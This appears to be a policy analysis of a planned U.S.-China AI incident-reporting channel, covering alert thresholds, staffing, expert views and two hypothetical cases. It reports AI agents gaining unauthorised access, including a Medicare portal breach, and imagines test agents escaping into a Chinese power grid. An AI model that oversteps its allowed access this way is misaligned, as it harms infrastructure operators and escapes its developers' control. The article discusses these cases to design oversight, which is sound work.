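By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what such terms might look like. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The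 country whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless.

An AI incident channel first needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests a low threshold, under which an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not the one Chan expects.

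Triolo's test would produce earlier warnings, since nobody knows when an intruder first gets in how much damage it will do. It could also produce so many minor alerts that the governments miss an important one. They could instead list a few kinds of system, such as power grids, hospitals and military networks, and report any unauthorised entry into them, whether or not it caused damage.

Chinese negotiators seem to want to settle definitions early. According to UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state media quoted people involved in the talks as saying that the next session should classify AI risks by type and severity. They said it should also decide which incidents the governments report, how quickly, and what information they share. The account argued that the two sides cannot coordinate anything later if they cannot agree on what a major risk is.

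The line would be hard to staff. Bessent and He are too senior to staff it themselves, and neither has a technical staff for AI. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot give developers orders, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence and considerable technical skill, but it spies on China, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to treat it as a neutral contact.

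China has no single equivalent of CAISI. Its AI safety association, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but it has no power over companies. The internet regulator has that power but does not specialise in frontier risks. Triolo thinks each government would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that a warning about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach the two presidents quickly.

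Those officials can pass on only what they know. Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and the state laws did not clearly cover OpenAI's agents. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington as it took to tell Australia, the warning would have reached Beijing about a month late, even with a perfect hotline.

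A warning is also useful only if it changes what somebody does. Nothing either government has published requires the recipient to reply or refrain from retaliating, or the sender to stop the agent. Officials may not even answer the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Case one: American agents in a Chinese power grid

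Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them get onto the internet and into the control network of a Chinese power company. They cause no blackouts, but Chinese engineers discover the intrusion before the American company does, and the traffic comes from rented servers in Virginia. To the engineers, the accident looks the same as the American government preparing an attack.

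Beijing uses the channel to ask what is happening. The American official on duty does not know, because the company has not noticed or reported it, so the official has to call the laboratories one by one. If the official denies government involvement too early, Beijing will have little reason to believe the denial, since an attacker would say the same.

The best evidence of an accident would be that the intrusion stops. If the model is closed and runs on servers the company owns or rents, the company can shut the agents down within minutes of identifying them. It could then give the Chinese engineers the times of entry, the accounts the agents used and a list of the files they changed, so the engineers could check for anything left behind.

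A full record would also show how the agents got in. That could reveal a software flaw that American intelligence agencies use, or a testing method the company wants to keep secret. The governments would do better to agree beforehand on a short list of facts that each must share, because a lawyer who has to review every line during a crisis will approve very little.

A warning from Washington would reassure Beijing more if American companies reported promptly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing first thinks the intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning in 90% of accidents, and in 10% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. After a warning, Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 50% to 10%. If late reporting means that Washington can warn of only 30% of accidents, the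 same warning should lower the estimate only to 25%.

A reporting channel that usually works also has a drawback, because it makes each missed warning more alarming. In the first case, silence would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to 90%, since it would expect to hear about an accident. In the second case, the estimate would rise only to 56%. Both governments would therefore need a way to say "we are still checking".

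The United States and China break into each other's networks, and either could also use the channel to blame a failed operation on a runaway agent. Requiring technical evidence and a shutdown would make that lie harder to tell, though not impossible.

### Case two: stolen weights

Suppose somebody copies the weights of an unreleased American model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company tells the FBI, which does not know whether the thief is a criminal gang or the Chinese state.

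The two governments' interests are much less alike here. In the first case, Washington wants Beijing to know the truth as soon as possible. By warning Beijing after a theft, Washington could alert the thief that investigators have noticed. Even if China was not involved, Chinese intelligence would learn from the warning that a valuable file was for sale. Washington also could not rely on asking for the file back, because the holder can keep a copy.

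Washington might still send a limited warning. If investigators had good evidence that criminals held the model, American officials could tell Beijing what kind of attacks were likely and which software to repair, without describing the model. Chinese police could then look for the sellers, and Chinese hospitals could protect themselves. This would serve Bessent's stated aim of keeping such capabilities from non-state actors. If the evidence pointed to the Chinese government, American officials would probably keep quiet or make a formal accusation through other channels.

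A word such as "incident" covers events that need different rules. Automatic notification makes sense for runaway AI agents, since both governments benefit from a fast response. Reporting of model thefts is better left to each government's discretion, at least at first. If an agreement required immediate notice of every stolen model, both governments would probably ignore that requirement, and each violation would weaken trust in the rest of the agreement.

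### Bessent in April and in November

In April Bessent warned against letting any nation but the United States set the global standard, and attacked Sanders for bringing in foreigners to discuss AI rules. By November he was preparing to compare testing methods with the Chinese government, an idea close to the "safe zones" Xue Lan had proposed at Sanders's meeting.

One reading is that Bessent changed course, and that the attack on Hugging Face in July gave him a reason to. In September he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack and that the laboratories could slow their work at any time, according to 信報財經新聞. The talks also broadened. In May he spoke mainly of keeping powerful models away from terrorists, and by November he also spoke of tests before release and alerts about each side's own models.

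His statements can also be read as consistent. He said in May that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and he repeated on 20 November that "we must stay ahead". According to Frudd, he called the race and the military understanding "two very different" matters. In the November speech he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. None of this gives China a say in American rules. Chan agrees that confidence in the American lead gives Trump "more leeway" to approve the talks, The Straits Times reports.

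The second reading fits his statements about power better, since he held the same view before and after the Hugging Face attack. But it does not justify the complaint about foreign nationals. If it is useful for an American official to compare safety tests with a Chinese vice premier, a senator can also benefit from listening to a Chinese professor. Sanders's panel was public and disclosed nothing secret, which weakens a reply Bessent might make, that he controls what his own delegation discloses.

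If talks are possible only while the United States leads, as his theory holds, they will end as China catches up, when two equally capable rivals would need them most. The Cold War does not support the theory well. Washington and Moscow opened their first talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, as the Soviet Union was drawing level in long-range missiles.

### What the talks could do

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the approach that requires the least from the two governments "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer, and the two share what they learn where this helps. An American regulator might adopt a Chinese test in an American rule, without any promise from Beijing to do the same. Neither side relies on the other's restraint, so cheating is hardly possible.

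Christina Knight and Scott Singer put a shared understanding of risk first, which is close to what the Chinese negotiators asked for in October. As the two cases show, officials who disagree about whether an escaped agent is an emergency will misread each other's warnings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise told VOA that a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit".

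Brookings scholars favour a narrow technical agenda and gradual confidence-building. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the maritime safety talks that American and Chinese military officers have held since 1998. They find that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. Even so, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

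Some Chinese experts want much the same. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on safety evaluation, rehearsals of AI emergencies and communication about incidents. Rehearsals would be especially useful, because an hour spent on the power grid case would show both governments which contact details were wrong and which information officials weren't permitted to share.

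Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, doubt that such talks change anything. The record since 2024 gives their view considerable support. The Geneva talks led to no second round, the Lima statement repeated a commitment the United States had already made, and the Shenzhen understanding has no published text. The talks have not eased the competition either, as Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

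Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. But VOA reported that he also told a panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

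These doubts are convincing about limits on development. Nothing in the talks would stop a Chinese or American company from training a more dangerous model, and supporters of the talks should not present them as a substitute for rules. The doubts are weaker about the incident channel, which is meant to prevent one kind of mistake. The channel could go unused for years and still be worthwhile if it prevented one such mistake, but that requires someone to answer and have reliable information to give. So far it is only a sentence in a fact sheet. An early test of whether it can work is whether the two governments have named its staff and defined an incident by January, when the trade truce comes up for renewal.

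### One country's rules and two countries' talks

The two governments have started talking without first deciding whose rules the world should follow. The United States kept its export controls, its voluntary reviews and its opposition to global governance, and China kept its licensing of public chatbots. This suggests that a country can write its own rules and still work with a rival on AI safety.

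An agreement with China to share warnings about escaped AI agents would also require a domestic rule. The United States cannot promise China a prompt warning about an escaped American agent unless American law requires the company responsible to report the escape to the US government.

The United States has to choose between setting its own rules and shaping them with other countries only when an agreement would require it to give something up. A treaty that capped training runs would take that decision away from Congress for as long as the treaty lasted, and a shared definition of a dangerous model would limit how freely either government could define one later. The current talks stop well short of such commitments, so Bessent can support them and still want the United States to set the standard.
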